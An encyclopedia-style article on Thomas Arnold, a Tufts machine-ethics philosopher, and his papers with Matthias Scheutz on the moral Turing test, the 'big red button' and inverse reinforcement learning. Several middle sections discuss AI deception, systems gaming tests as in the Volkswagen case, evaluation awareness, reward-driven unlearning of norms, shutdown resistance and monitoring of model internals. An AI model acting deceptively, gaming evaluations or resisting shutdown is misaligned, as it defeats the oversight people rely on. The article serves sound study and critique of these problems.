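# Thomas Arnold, philosopher of machine ethics at the Tufts Human-Robot Interaction Lab

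## From the study of religion to a robotics laboratory

Thomas Arnold is an American scholar of philosophy and religion who works on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence at Tufts University, near Boston. Most of his papers come from the university's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory, and he wrote most of them with its director, Matthias Scheutz. The papers are about how to judge the ethics of a machine and how a machine could learn what people expect of it. Many also deal with what happens when a robot and a person share a small space.

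Arnold's work falls between machine ethics, the project of building ethical standards into how machines make decisions, and human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots behave toward, understand and affect each other. A Tufts University course page, *Human Robot Interaction* (2019), places HRI at the intersection of psychology, human factors engineering, computer science and robotics. One of the field's more persistent findings is that people do not treat robots the way they expect to. In a podcast interview, The ConversAItion's *Ethical Human-Robot Interactions*, Arnold described studies in which researchers told participants that a robot understood only three commands. When the robot said "no" to a command, participants started negotiating with it in language they had just been told it could not understand.

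A norm is a shared expectation about what one should or should not do in a given situation. Arnold's example on the podcast was offering to take a guest's coat, which is natural inside a restaurant but very strange ten feet outside it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. This suits problems where success is easy to state, such as the board game Go, where only winning counts. Arnold has returned several times to the question of whether such training could produce anything like the coat norm.

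### Training, and an aversion to AI

Arnold studied classics and philosophy as an undergraduate at Stanford and then took a master's in theological studies at Harvard Divinity School, according to AI and Faith. That organisation, which brings religious thinkers into debates about AI ethics, announced him as one of its founding experts in 2019. His doctoral work, in Harvard's Committee on the Study of Religion, is about the appeal to experience in the philosophy of religion, which means basing a religious claim on what a person has felt or undergone, such as a vision or a sense of presence.

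An older author note, reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, ties the dissertation to Ludwig Wittgenstein. The choice makes sense, since Wittgenstein argued that words for inner states get their meaning from public use, which makes it hard to treat private experience alone as evidence. The note also lists American pragmatism, feminist theology and cognitive science among Arnold's interests, and mentions a book on William James and Josiah Royce that he was co-editing.

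He does not appear to have finished the doctorate. That author's note belongs to a textbook with a 2012 copyright, and it already has him "currently completing" the dissertation. AI and Faith had him wrapping it up in 2019. Tufts University's *A Robot in Care Space* (2023), the notice for a class he gave that April, has him completing it still, and so does his profile, AI and Faith's *Thomas Arnold*, as of July 2026. Online profiles go stale, so the last of these is weak evidence taken alone, but no later notice of a degree contradicts it. (One podcast listing from December 2019 calls him "Professor Arnold". His titles at Tufts were research associate and lecturer.)

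In AI and Faith's interview *Thomas Arnold / Theology, AI, and Human-Robot Interaction*, Arnold described joining a robotics laboratory as less an interest than a comeuppance, of the kind that Aeschylus and Sophocles would have seen as punishment for hubris. The AI enthusiasts at Stanford, mostly students of "symbolic systems", had annoyed him by turning questions about meaning and mind into questions about what a neural network could do. He took more classics courses because classics seemed to deal with living people in the thick of history.

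Religious studies appealed to him for the same reason. Ethical theory did not appeal to him, at least in the form of trolley problems, in which a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. They seemed to him to miss how communities actually struggle to live well, through symbol, narrative and ritual.

Talking with Scheutz changed Arnold's mind. Scheutz described the problems the laboratory faced in designing and training social robots, and Arnold came to think that his disdain for formal methods had been "kind of a cop out". He reasoned that if the depths he had been studying were real, they ought to be able to inform and challenge what computer scientists build. This is a demanding standard, because a scholar of religion must offer engineers something they can use and may find that there is nothing to offer.

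### Scheutz's laboratory

Arnold arrived at the lab sometime between about 2012 and 2015. On the podcast, which dates from the end of 2019, he said that seven years earlier he could not have imagined working at a robotics lab. His entry in an online bibliography of computer science lists 18 papers under his Tufts affiliation between 2015 and 2023. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, the first on the list, presents a version of the trolley problem that involves a robot. He continued to have doubts about such dilemmas, and a 2017 paper is titled *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*.

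Scheutz was likely to win over a philosopher. According to Tufts HRI Lab's *Our Team*, he holds one doctorate in philosophy, from the University of Vienna, and another in cognitive science and computer science, from Indiana University. His laboratory aims to let people instruct robots in ordinary language and question them about their performance and decisions. A robot that lacks some knowledge should learn it from a person on the spot. It should also be able to justify its behaviour "with recourse to norms and ethical principles", according to Tufts School of Engineering's *Research*.

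That last aim creates work for someone like Arnold, because somebody has to say what an acceptable reason is, and to whom the robot owes it, before an engineer can build a robot that gives one. On the podcast, Arnold described the laboratory as a roundtable where someone who thinks about what people hold sacred, and what they would feel as a violation, sits beside someone who plans how a robot arm should pick something up; neither understands the whole problem.

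Arnold also tries to make discussion of robots less alarmist. When strangers hear what he does, they mention *Terminator*, and he tells them that he has to worry about a robot tripping on carpet. He is partly joking, but he also thinks ethical trouble starts in ordinary encounters that designers have not thought through.

Eleven of the 18 papers appeared between 2016 and 2018. They include his arguments against the moral Turing test and the "big red button", his critique of learning values from behaviour, and a study of robot touch. Later work addressed consent and explanation.

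### Teaching, and the use of cases

In 2019 Arnold was also a lecturer in the Tufts computer science department, where he helped design and teach a course called "Ethics for AI, Robotics, and Human-Robot Interaction". Tufts listed the course as a special topic in its *Spring 2019 Course Descriptions*, and a year later it had its own course number.

According to Tufts University's *Spring 2020 Course Descriptions*, the syllabus opens with three families of ethical theory. Virtue ethics starts from character, deontology from duties, and utilitarianism from the consequences of an act for everyone's welfare. The course links these theories to ways of building an artificial agent, which may follow rules, maximise a utility score, or run on a set of behaviours. A programmer who writes rules for a robot and a philosopher who believes in duties both assume that someone can state in advance what makes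 an act right, and they face the same problems when the rules conflict.

Students then contrast rule-based reasoning with decision-making by policy. In machine learning, a policy maps situations to actions, and the system often learns it from reward. A policy can produce good conduct without containing any statement of why the conduct is good, and much of what Arnold and Scheutz have written is about this limitation.

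The course then covers moral psychology, how people and machines behave together, and finally the social, economic, legal and military effects of the technology. By autumn 2022, the undergraduate version required senior standing or the instructor's permission, and graduate students in the HRI programme took a separate section, according to Tufts University's *Fall 2022 Course Descriptions*.

In his April 2023 class, Arnold started with a single design problem, a robot for the care of old people, and asked which interests, values and norms such a design might uphold or challenge. He then turned to how technical decisions, including those about chatbots, could be held to standards of care, and what ethics might mean for the rest of computer science.

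Arnold had worked this way before he had anything to do with robots. *Ethics for Psychologists* (Tien, Davis and colleagues, 2012), a 568-page casebook with Arnold as the third of four authors, teaches the American Psychological Association's ethics code through vignettes of difficult situations that a psychologist might meet in practice. According to the publisher's description on RedShelf, students examine a dilemma from several perspectives, including legal and multicultural ones, and work out a decision they can defend, rather than simply looking up "the right thing to do".

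Arnold recommended the same method to companies. On the podcast he cited a *WIRED* article by Emily Dreyfuss about a couple who vented after work by swearing at Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, until their two-year-old began to do it too. Nobody had foreseen that, and Arnold argued that designers could foresee more if they treated imagining the interaction, in detail and with other people in the room, as part of the engineering. The advice is sensible, but a case that looks obvious in hindsight is poor evidence that a design team would have thought of it.

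Besides Tufts, he has taught at Harvard, Stonehill College in Massachusetts and Tsinghua University in Beijing. He has taught ethics in both religious studies and computer science departments.

### Care, policy and religion

Arnold told AI and Faith that he had been led toward care work by his interest in how robots physically affect people and in who can hold an AI system to account. If a patient with dementia spends the day with an automated assistant, a nurse needs to know enough about the system to correct it or to notice that it has broken. The nurse may also need grounds to tell a superior that it is not fit for the ward.

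A 2019 workshop called "Coding Caring" took up questions of this kind, with support from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford project that reports periodically on AI's effects on society. The project page at Stanford PACS uses the term "Intimate AI" for smart devices that diagnose Alzheimer's disease, pet avatars that watch over dementia patients and chatbots that help treat veterans with post-traumatic stress.

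The organisers wanted to know what idea of care such products already contain, whether a machine could have anything like attentiveness or compassion, and which forms of care a machine might give better than a person. They also raised economic questions about the new labour relationships that arise when care happens at a distance, and about the danger of treating loneliness as a symptom without addressing its causes.

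Arnold's role in the workshop is a little uncertain. Both Tufts and AI and Faith call him a co-organiser, but the Stanford page, written before the event, lists four conveners without him. He may well have helped to run the workshop, though those four wrote the report of its findings, *Coding Caring* (Niker, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2019).

Arnold also served on the programme committee for the 2019 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES, 2019). As of 2023 he represented the laboratory at the Partnership on AI, where companies, universities and civil-society groups discuss responsible practice. Partnership on AI's *Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University (HRI Lab)* describes the lab as committed to grounding ethical reflection "in the real contexts where autonomous systems will operate", which is close to how Arnold puts it.

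He now co-leads the programmes team at AI and Faith, where he has said most about what scholars of religion can add to AI ethics. He mainly argues that their training teaches them to recognise appeals to transcendence. He borrows the French philosopher Jean-Luc Marion's distinction between the idol and the icon. AI is an idol when marketing sells a shallow image of intelligence and improvement. It can be closer to an icon when it offers real help or prompts people to reconsider what life is about. In a conversation that VatorNews carried, Arnold said that a superhuman machine was a long way off, if it ever came, but that people might be worshipping it already. His forecast looks weaker now that AI systems outdo experts in parts of mathematics, though his remark about worship does not depend on it.

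His other argument resembles those of the pragmatists he had studied. He asks what a theology amounts to if it has no bearing on the systems people use every day, and he sees AI as a way to find out where a commitment makes a difference. For example, he believes that pastoral care can differ from clinical care, since a chaplain may help a person face death where a clinician looks for something to treat. But he adds that asserting this is not enough, and that he would have to work it through with nurses, administrators, social workers and roboticists to see what meets real needs.

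Arnold claims that scholars of religion notice things that a discussion among engineers could miss, and that they should test what they notice against particular cases. An anthropologist or a psychologist might fairly reply that their disciplines study norms and taboos too, and nothing Arnold says shows that only a scholar of religion could do this work.

### His present post

Arnold's most recent dated role at Tufts is as a staff member of the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a university-wide centre for AI research that officially launched on 28 February 2025 (Tufts Now, *For Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence's launch, presenters set the stage*, 2025). Scheutz directs the institute's Human-AI Interaction Center. Arnold was one of two institute staff members who helped him organise an evening of talks and posters at Tufts (Tufts School of Engineering, *AI research discovery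 event highlights interdisciplinary strength at Tufts University*), held on 8 December 2025 (Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence, *Events*).

It is less clear whether he still holds a post in the laboratory itself. His AI and Faith profile called him a research associate there as of July 2026, but the laboratory's team page did not list him on 2 December 2026. The Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *People* page did not list him in February 2026 either, two months after the event he helped run. That second absence is weak evidence that he left, because the page covers leaders, faculty and researchers, and the institute's *AI Ecosystem* notes that some of the institute's listings are left over from earlier initiatives. No Tufts page announces a departure.

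## How a machine's ethics should be judged

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, the 2015 trolley study, was about the moral norms people apply to robots. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) took up the prior question of how anyone could tell whether a machine's ethics are good enough.

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine passes for intelligent if human judges who question it cannot tell its answers from a person's. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Allen, Varner and Zinser described a moral Turing test, which restricts the conversation to morality. If judges cannot tell the machine's answers from a human's, the machine counts, on some definitions, as morally intelligent. Because judges might recognize a machine by answers that are better than a person's, Allen and his colleagues also suggested a comparative version, in which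 judges decide whose answers are more moral and the machine has to do at least as well as the human.

Allen and his colleagues had themselves cautioned about the idea, and by 2016 nobody had worked it out in detail. Researchers still kept returning to it when they discussed what to require of robots.

### The case against imitation

Arnold and Scheutz point out that judges in a moral Turing test compare a machine's answers, or in some versions its acts, with a person's, but do not see how the machine arrived at them. So if a machine could match people and still be unfit to be trusted with a patient or a car, matching people is the wrong standard.

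Deception is one way this could happen. A system that has learned to look decent may be doing so for some other end, and the more decent it looks, the more easily it passes. In *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz later put the worry in terms of etiquette, asking what assures people that a robot with good manners is not using its manners to collect reward. A machine can also pass while reasoning badly. People often reach a sensible verdict for poor reasons, so a machine that copies both will only look more human.

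The remaining premise is that matching human behavior may be too low a standard. Suppose a car's sensors can detect a pedestrian in the dark long before a driver could. If the car brakes as late as a tired driver would, the judges will notice nothing odd, even though its makers should have required it to brake sooner.

These arguments concern what people should know before they rely on a machine, so they have less force against someone who wants to know something else. The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn argues in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) that the test is good enough to establish that an AI can act morally. One could accept that and still refuse to let the machine run a hospital ward. The two positions conflict over deception, because a test that a skilled deceiver can pass does not establish much.

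Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test measures how well a machine talks about morality and ignores what it does. They count Arnold and Scheutz as allies, but this is only partly right, because Arnold and Scheutz also reject versions of the test based on action, since a machine can imitate both actions and talk.

### Verification

Their alternative is verification, by which they mean a transparent set of principles, rules, inferences and plans from which people can predict how a system will behave. Computer scientists usually use the word only for a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The philosopher James Moor calls such a machine an explicit ethical agent, which represents ethical principles and reasons with them, whereas an implicit ethical agent acts in line with such principles but contains no statement of them.

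In a case adapted from the 2018 paper, a robot cleans a house where a child lives. One of its rules forbids causing a child pain, except pain that serves the child's good, as when the robot has to carry a child with a broken leg to a doctor. An inspector who reads this rule can work out that the robot will stop cleaning if it is hurting the child, and that it will lift the injured child despite the cries, without having to stage either scene. A judge who relied on imitation would have to watch both scenes and would still have to guess what the robot would do in the next one.

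However, the prediction can only be as good as the robot's perception. If the robot mistakes the child for a doll, it won't apply the rule. Arnold and Scheutz describe a similar failure in a self-driving car that learns to stop recognising pedestrians waiting at junctions, because it arrives sooner when it does not slow down for them. The car's software would still contain a rule about pedestrians, but the car would not apply it to them. Arnold and Scheutz answer that a system must have no authority to revise its principles or the meaning of the terms in them. This would stop the car from unlearning what a pedestrian is, but it would not help a car that failed to detect a pedestrian in the first place.

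### How people rate a machine's moral answers

Large language models can hold a conversation about right and wrong, which no machine could do when Arnold and Scheutz wrote, and psychologists have since run the experiment.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a passerby at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A student had written one passage in each pair and OpenAI's GPT-4 the other, but at first the participants did not know that a machine was involved. They agreed more with GPT-4's passages and rated them as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous. The ratings for compassion, emotion and bias did not differ reliably. The researchers then revealed that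 a computer had written one passage in each pair, and 80% of the participants picked out the computer's passage more than half the time.

GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that its answers may have stood out because they were better. If so, GPT-4 failed the original test because it did better than people. But the participants may have had simpler clues. Seven in ten said the passages differed in length, and as many mentioned word choice. GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324 for the human ones.

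The high ratings are open to a similar doubt, as a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes them to style. The human competition was also modest, since the passages were the best from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. Professional ethicists are a harder comparison, but a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues found that people can see models' moral advice as equal to or better than that of ethicists, according to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026).

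People's judgments of moral answers also depend on who they think wrote them. For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two models of the GPT-3.5 family, which were several generations old when the study appeared. Another 153 participants, paid a small amount for each correct guess, identified the source 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. In the most distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, they agreed more with the machines' answers than with the human ones. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, regardless of who had written them. Length, typos and first-person pronouns influenced those beliefs.

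These findings bear most directly on the premise that human likeness is too low a standard. GPT-4's ratings support that premise, and they also favour the comparative test, which does not limit the standard to human likeness. The findings do not address the objections about deception and poor reasoning, because neither experiment could show how a model had reached its answer.

Other studies give some reason to worry about that. Kilov and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), describe 2022 work in which language models outscored people on ethics datasets, but researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. *Tracing Moral Foundations* cites evidence that models' judgments of particular cases depart from the principles they state, and that their justifications change with the apparent identity of the person asking. Newer models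 may well do better, but approval ratings would not show it.

Some researchers on language models have since moved toward Arnold and Scheutz's view. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They warn that a model may imitate reasoning without understanding. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a decision that would require proof of competence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also suspect that existing evaluations miss the reasoning that matters. These researchers agree with Arnold and Scheutz more about the problem than the remedy,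 since a model could be competent in Haas and colleagues' sense without containing any written rules.

### The big red button

In the 2018 paper, Arnold and Scheutz apply the same distrust of outward behaviour to emergency shutdown. *Newsweek* had run a headline about one piece of research on the subject, claiming that Google's "big red button" could save the world from AI. Arnold and Scheutz respond to proposals by Orseau and Armstrong, by Riedl, and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, all of which are meant to ensure that a system trained by reward gains no reason to resist a shutdown.

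Arnold and Scheutz grant, for the sake of argument, that such a button works, but they write that "the whole ethical ballgame might be before the button push." The operator still has to know when to press it. Waiting until the system misbehaves means that some harm has already occurred. Acting sooner requires a way to predict the misbehavior, which the button does not provide, and it is not obvious how much risk would justify a shutdown.

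Some faults never cause a moment of alarm. One of their examples is a program that guards a web server and learns as it runs. It starts letting some harmful traffic through, and nothing seems wrong until an attacker finds the gap. Prejudices that a system picks up in training can also do damage unnoticed, and shutting the system down does not remove them. If it restarts with the same learning, it may return to the point where someone stopped it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch in 2016, after it started posting abuse, but the posts were already public and the fault lay in how Tay had learned.

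In other cases people see the danger, but the company will not stop. Arnold and Scheutz mention that Uber kept its self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco in 2016 even though a cyclists' group had warned that the cars made dangerous right turns.

They propose recurring tests in simulated situations to find faults before they cause harm. They would keep the button, but as "just one form of back-up, not the safeguard entire".

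Their best example of a fault hidden by good results is Volkswagen. In 2015 the company admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. The cars were clean by the measure regulators used. This took no superintelligence, and there was never an emergency in which someone might have pressed an off button. Switching the cars off would not have helped anyway, because the flaw had to be found and corrected.

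The Volkswagen case supports verification less well than it may seem to. Researchers exposed the company by measuring exhaust on the open road, which is also a test of outward results, though a more realistic one. The deception was the work of engineers, so whoever checks a machine must be able to check its maker too. Arnold and Scheutz leave open how makers should be checked, and say they make no recommendations about which institutions should run or regulate the tests.

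Language models now raise the Volkswagen problem even though no engineer intends it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cites Anthropic's work on "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, as an influence on his thinking.

### Stopping, checking and reading a neural network

Arnold and Scheutz accept the button as a back-up, so they differ little from the people they criticise. Someone can design a stop mechanism without claiming that stopping is enough, and Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that Orseau and Armstrong never claimed to be saving the world. A stop mechanism can be useful even if it cannot detect when it is needed. Arnold and Scheutz's own tests also depend on a working shutdown, because someone has to be able to stop a system that fails one. Their argument succeeds against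 anyone who treats the button as the whole plan, which in 2018 was mostly the press.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how hard it is to time a pause well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August the company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. One reason was an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Another was early evidence that a coming model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In responding to that evidence, the company acted on a warning, as Arnold and Scheutz would want. The next pause, from 20 September to 1 October, came only after a research model had gained limited internet access.

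In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also uses evidence-based safety arguments and reviews models as they move from research to staff use to release. This is roughly what the 2018 paper recommends, with the stop button as a backup to the checks.

A company may not take the checks seriously. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that the point of slowing down is for labs to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios reported her remark in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) but saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would do so.

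Arnold and Scheutz concede a deeper problem with verification. It suits systems whose designers write the rules down, but in a system trained by reward, any norms are at best implicit in the reward. They thought it naive to expect every designer to build explicit ethical agents, and correctly predicted that most systems in the near future would be implicit ethical agents at best. The simulated tests were their second choice, for systems whose workings nobody can read, and they say that passing one does not guarantee ethical conduct.

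Researchers can now read a little of a language model's internal activity. *Tracing Moral Foundations* cites a 2025 finding that moral categories, such as harm and fairness, can be identified in it. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate that activity into ordinary text. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translation into text was proving tractable. The company already uses tools of this kind in its production monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

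This is more than Arnold and Scheutz could have relied on in 2018, but it is not yet verification in their sense. A monitor may detect a bad decision as a model makes it. To verify the model, an inspector would need to know the principles it decides by and be able to predict from them what it will do in a new case.

### Whether to build moral machines at all

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons researchers give for building machines capable of moral reasoning and find them inadequate. They argue that commercial development should stop until someone offers good reasons.

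Van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticise Scheutz, among others. He had written that any ordinary decision can become morally charged if an artificial agent's choice might cause harm, and that morally competent robots are the only way to minimise that harm. They reply that by this reasoning factory robots would need moral competence, and so would phones and kettles if leaking personal data counts as harm. A therapy dog also works in a morally sensitive setting, and people train it to be safe without expecting it to reason about ethics. People prevent harm from machines by putting guards on lawn mowers and keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, the subject is safety, and calling a robot "moral" only encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

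Arnold could grant much of this. Verification requires that people be able to read the rules behind a robot's conduct, not that they believe the robot is a moral agent, and the 2018 paper leaves humans responsible for designing better systems. He need not insist on more where a guard or a restricted setting is enough.

But a blade guard works because the blade is always in the same place. A robot that helps a dementia patient to wash can be physically safe and still humiliate the patient, and a door sensor would not prevent that. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics is more than safety, so it is awkward for them to offer safety features as the alternative. They could still answer that such a robot should not be washing patients, and the argument for verification does not refute this.

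### Arnold on catastrophic risk

In the 2018 paper, Arnold and Scheutz warned against "becoming consumed with hazy long-term threats" while the problems of existing systems were neglected. They thought outsized claims about existential danger had made ethical concern look like futurism and alarmism. They did not say that such dangers were impossible, and they meant their own tests to work even on a system with malicious intent. Arnold was similarly careful on The ConversAItion in 2019. He qualified his line about carpets with the words "at this point" and added that there were "some definite large-scale AI issues".

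The complaint that people were imagining systems far more advanced than any in existence was fair in 2018 but is now out of date. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a response to models it had already built or was about to train. Arnold and Scheutz's point about timing matters more now than when they made it, since a more capable system can do more damage before anyone presses the button.

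## Learning norms or learning rewards

Verification needs explicit principles that someone has to supply, but nobody can list in advance every expectation a household robot will face. By 2015 some AI researchers hoped that a machine could instead work out what people want by watching them. Arnold wrote his most technical papers with Scheutz and Daniel Kasenberg, who was then also in the Tufts computer science department. In them, the three argue that watching people is not enough.

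### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses ordinary reinforcement learning. The system observes an agent's behaviour and infers the reward the agent seems to pursue. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave an example in a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. A robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy. It should conclude that people value coffee in the morning. Russell added that books, films and the web hold an enormous record of what people do and how others react to it.

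He hoped that IRL would help with value alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour fit what people want or value. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) explained why writing the values down might not work. Even a literal rendering of the law was far beyond the methods of the time, and would be unsatisfactory because lawmakers assume that the people who apply a law will bring their own background values to it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a very capable system might manipulate its own reward signal. They wrote that IRL "may offer a viable approach".

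That is a cautious sentence in a long list of research topics. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) argues against a stronger claim. It concludes that IRL by itself cannot train a machine to be moral, but Russell and his co-authors had not claimed that it could. Russell was also moving beyond pure observation. His January 2017 slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, describe a cooperative form of IRL in which the robot does not know what the person values and so has an incentive to ask. The critique applies fully only to a machine that watches and never asks. Such machines were still worth criticising, since *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of the field, found IRL and its variants among the common methods.

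### What behaviour leaves out

Arnold and his colleagues argue that people judge an act by four things that outward behaviour alone does not show: the agent's intentions, the agent's reasons, the norms that apply, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Their running example is someone opening a fire hydrant. She may want to put out a fire, or to cool the neighbourhood children during a heat wave. In a severe drought, either purpose may conflict with emergency limits on water use. Whether she acted well also depends on what else she could have done and whether she would have left the hydrant alone on an ordinary day.

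They also point out that two people can obey the same norm in different ways. One person who sees somebody in pain calls a nurse, while another rushes over and holds the sufferer's hand. A system that only compares actions would count these as contradictory.

A defender of IRL could fairly reply that inferring a reward is meant to identify the goal behind an action, and that both people in that example could be pursuing the same reward, relief of the other person's pain. IRL is less tied to surface behaviour than Arnold and colleagues suggest. But this reply doesn't address their second complaint, which is about accountability. Someone standing in a queue can explain that she is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how a queue works, and a bystander can correct her if she has joined the wrong one. A robot that has inferred a number for each situation can't give a bystander an explanation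 like this to correct.

### A thief and three rooms

The 2017 paper then considers what can go wrong in training, beginning with a bad example. In "ShopWorld", an agent with $50 is in a shop that sells a trinket for $30. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent, so buying it brings a net reward of 30. Leaving without paying brings 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the agent is caught. Each moment in the shop reduces the reward by 0.1.

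Arnold and his colleagues note that the agent will learn to steal if the risk is low enough. They do not work out how low, but a threshold follows from their numbers. Call the chance of getting caught *p*, ignore the small cost of time, and suppose that the thief keeps the trinket either way. Stealing is then worth 60 − 100*p* on average, which is more than 30 whenever *p* is below 0.3. (If the shop takes the trinket back, the threshold falls to about 0.19.)

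An IRL system that watches this thief will learn to steal. So would almost any system that learns from a thief, including one that uses the method Arnold's group prefers, and the paper concedes that this is a problem with learning morality by observation in general. Its specific objection to IRL is that the training is opaque, which makes it hard to correct what the robot has learned, for instance by talking to it.

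Even good examples leave gaps, because an IRL system does not control which situations it sees. It cannot safely fill those gaps by trial and error, since that could mean stabbing someone to learn that it should not. Norms exist partly so that people can rule out such acts without trying them.

The paper's most rigorous argument is about memory. Standard IRL relies on the Markov assumption, that the present state holds everything from the past that matters for what comes next. The paper describes three abstract states, which one can picture as three rooms in a row. A robot has to walk back and forth between the west and east rooms. If it enters the middle room from the west, it must go on to the east room, and if it enters from the east, it must go on to the west room. The correct action in the middle room therefore depends on which way the robot was heading, and a state that records only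 its location doesn't include that information.

By a standard theorem, if a reward depends only on the current room, the action and the next room, then some policy that always takes the same action in the same room earns at least as much as any other. No such reward can make walking back and forth better than every other policy, so IRL cannot learn that behavior from watching.

Arnold and colleagues say that any fixed policy will break the norms half the time. This is true if one scores its choices along the correct route, but a robot that follows its own policy can do much worse. If it always turns east in the middle room, it will cross correctly once and then shuttle between the middle and east rooms, breaking the second norm on every return. A robot without memory does best by tossing a coin in the middle room, and it still goes wrong half the time.

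Adding the previous room to the state would solve this case. But a robot prepared for every conceivable norm would need its whole history in the state, so it would never be in the same state twice. It could instead store only the morally relevant history, but the paper argues that something other than IRL would have to decide which history is relevant.

### Norms as limits on a reward

Arnold and his colleagues propose a hybrid that constrains a reward-seeking learner with explicit norms. They keep the learner because they agree that nobody could code all of morality by hand. In its simplest form, a norm makes an act or outcome obligatory, permitted or forbidden in some circumstance. The learner looks for the most reward among the options that satisfy the norms as far as possible.

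They illustrate this with an agent that moves on a three-by-three grid and can finish in either of two corners. The upper-left corner is easier to reach and may give a higher reward, but a norm forbids it, so the agent learns to go to the upper right. A large enough penalty on the forbidden corner would have had the same effect, so the example does not prove that norms are needed. Norms have the advantage that people can read and change them, and a single norm can cover many situations.

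Norms about the order of actions need temporal logic, which adds terms such as "next", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Planning methods for such rules already existed. A person might teach the robot a norm in ordinary language, which Scheutz and others had shown how to translate into logic. Or the robot might infer the norm from what people do, though in 2017 this was mostly a proposal.

### A robot that must remember consent

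In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) tested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a case closer to Arnold's interest in care. A robot looks after an ailing person and should give care if and only if the person currently wants it. At each time step, the person has a 10% chance of signalling consent and a 10% chance of signalling its withdrawal. The robot must act on the latest signal until another arrives.

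A program with the norm written into it demonstrated the right behaviour in 30 runs of 30 steps. The IRL system inferred a reward from these runs and acted on it. Over 500 trials it did about as well as random choice, giving care without consent or neglecting a person who wanted care in 30 to 70 percent of time steps.

The experiment shows less about memory than Kasenberg and his colleagues think. The state in their simulation includes whether the robot gave care at the previous step. Using only the state, a robot could therefore obey any new signal and otherwise repeat its last action. This policy is always right after the first signal. A reward of one point for every step that follows it would make it the best policy, and their definition of a reward allows this.

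The learner probably failed because its reward assigned a value to each of the six possible states and ignored the action. The person's signals arrive at random whatever the robot does, so such a reward makes the same action best in every state. The recipe also has a weakness, since a robot that makes a mistake once will repeat it until the next signal. But the three-room example has no such loophole, so it better supports the general argument about memory.

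Kasenberg and colleagues consider a broader objection, that a designer could simply add the person's current wish to the state. They agree that this would fix the example, but reply that anyone who relies on it in general must make one of three assumptions. The first is that designers will foresee which facts about the past matter, but knowing that is almost the same as knowing the norm, which would make IRL unnecessary. The second is that the state will contain everything that could matter, in which case the robot never encounters the same state twice. The third is that the system will adjust its own state as it learns, keeping only the history that each norm requires. They say their own method does this. They grant that a recurrent neural network might do it too, though people could not easily read what the network had stored.

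Their method, norm inference, searches for a rule in temporal logic that explains the observed behaviour. It scores rules higher if they are short and if the demonstrator breaks them much less than a robot acting at random would. The comparison with random behaviour keeps the program from selecting a rule that nobody can break. It measures a violation by how many time steps must be removed from the record for the rest to comply, with later steps counting for less.

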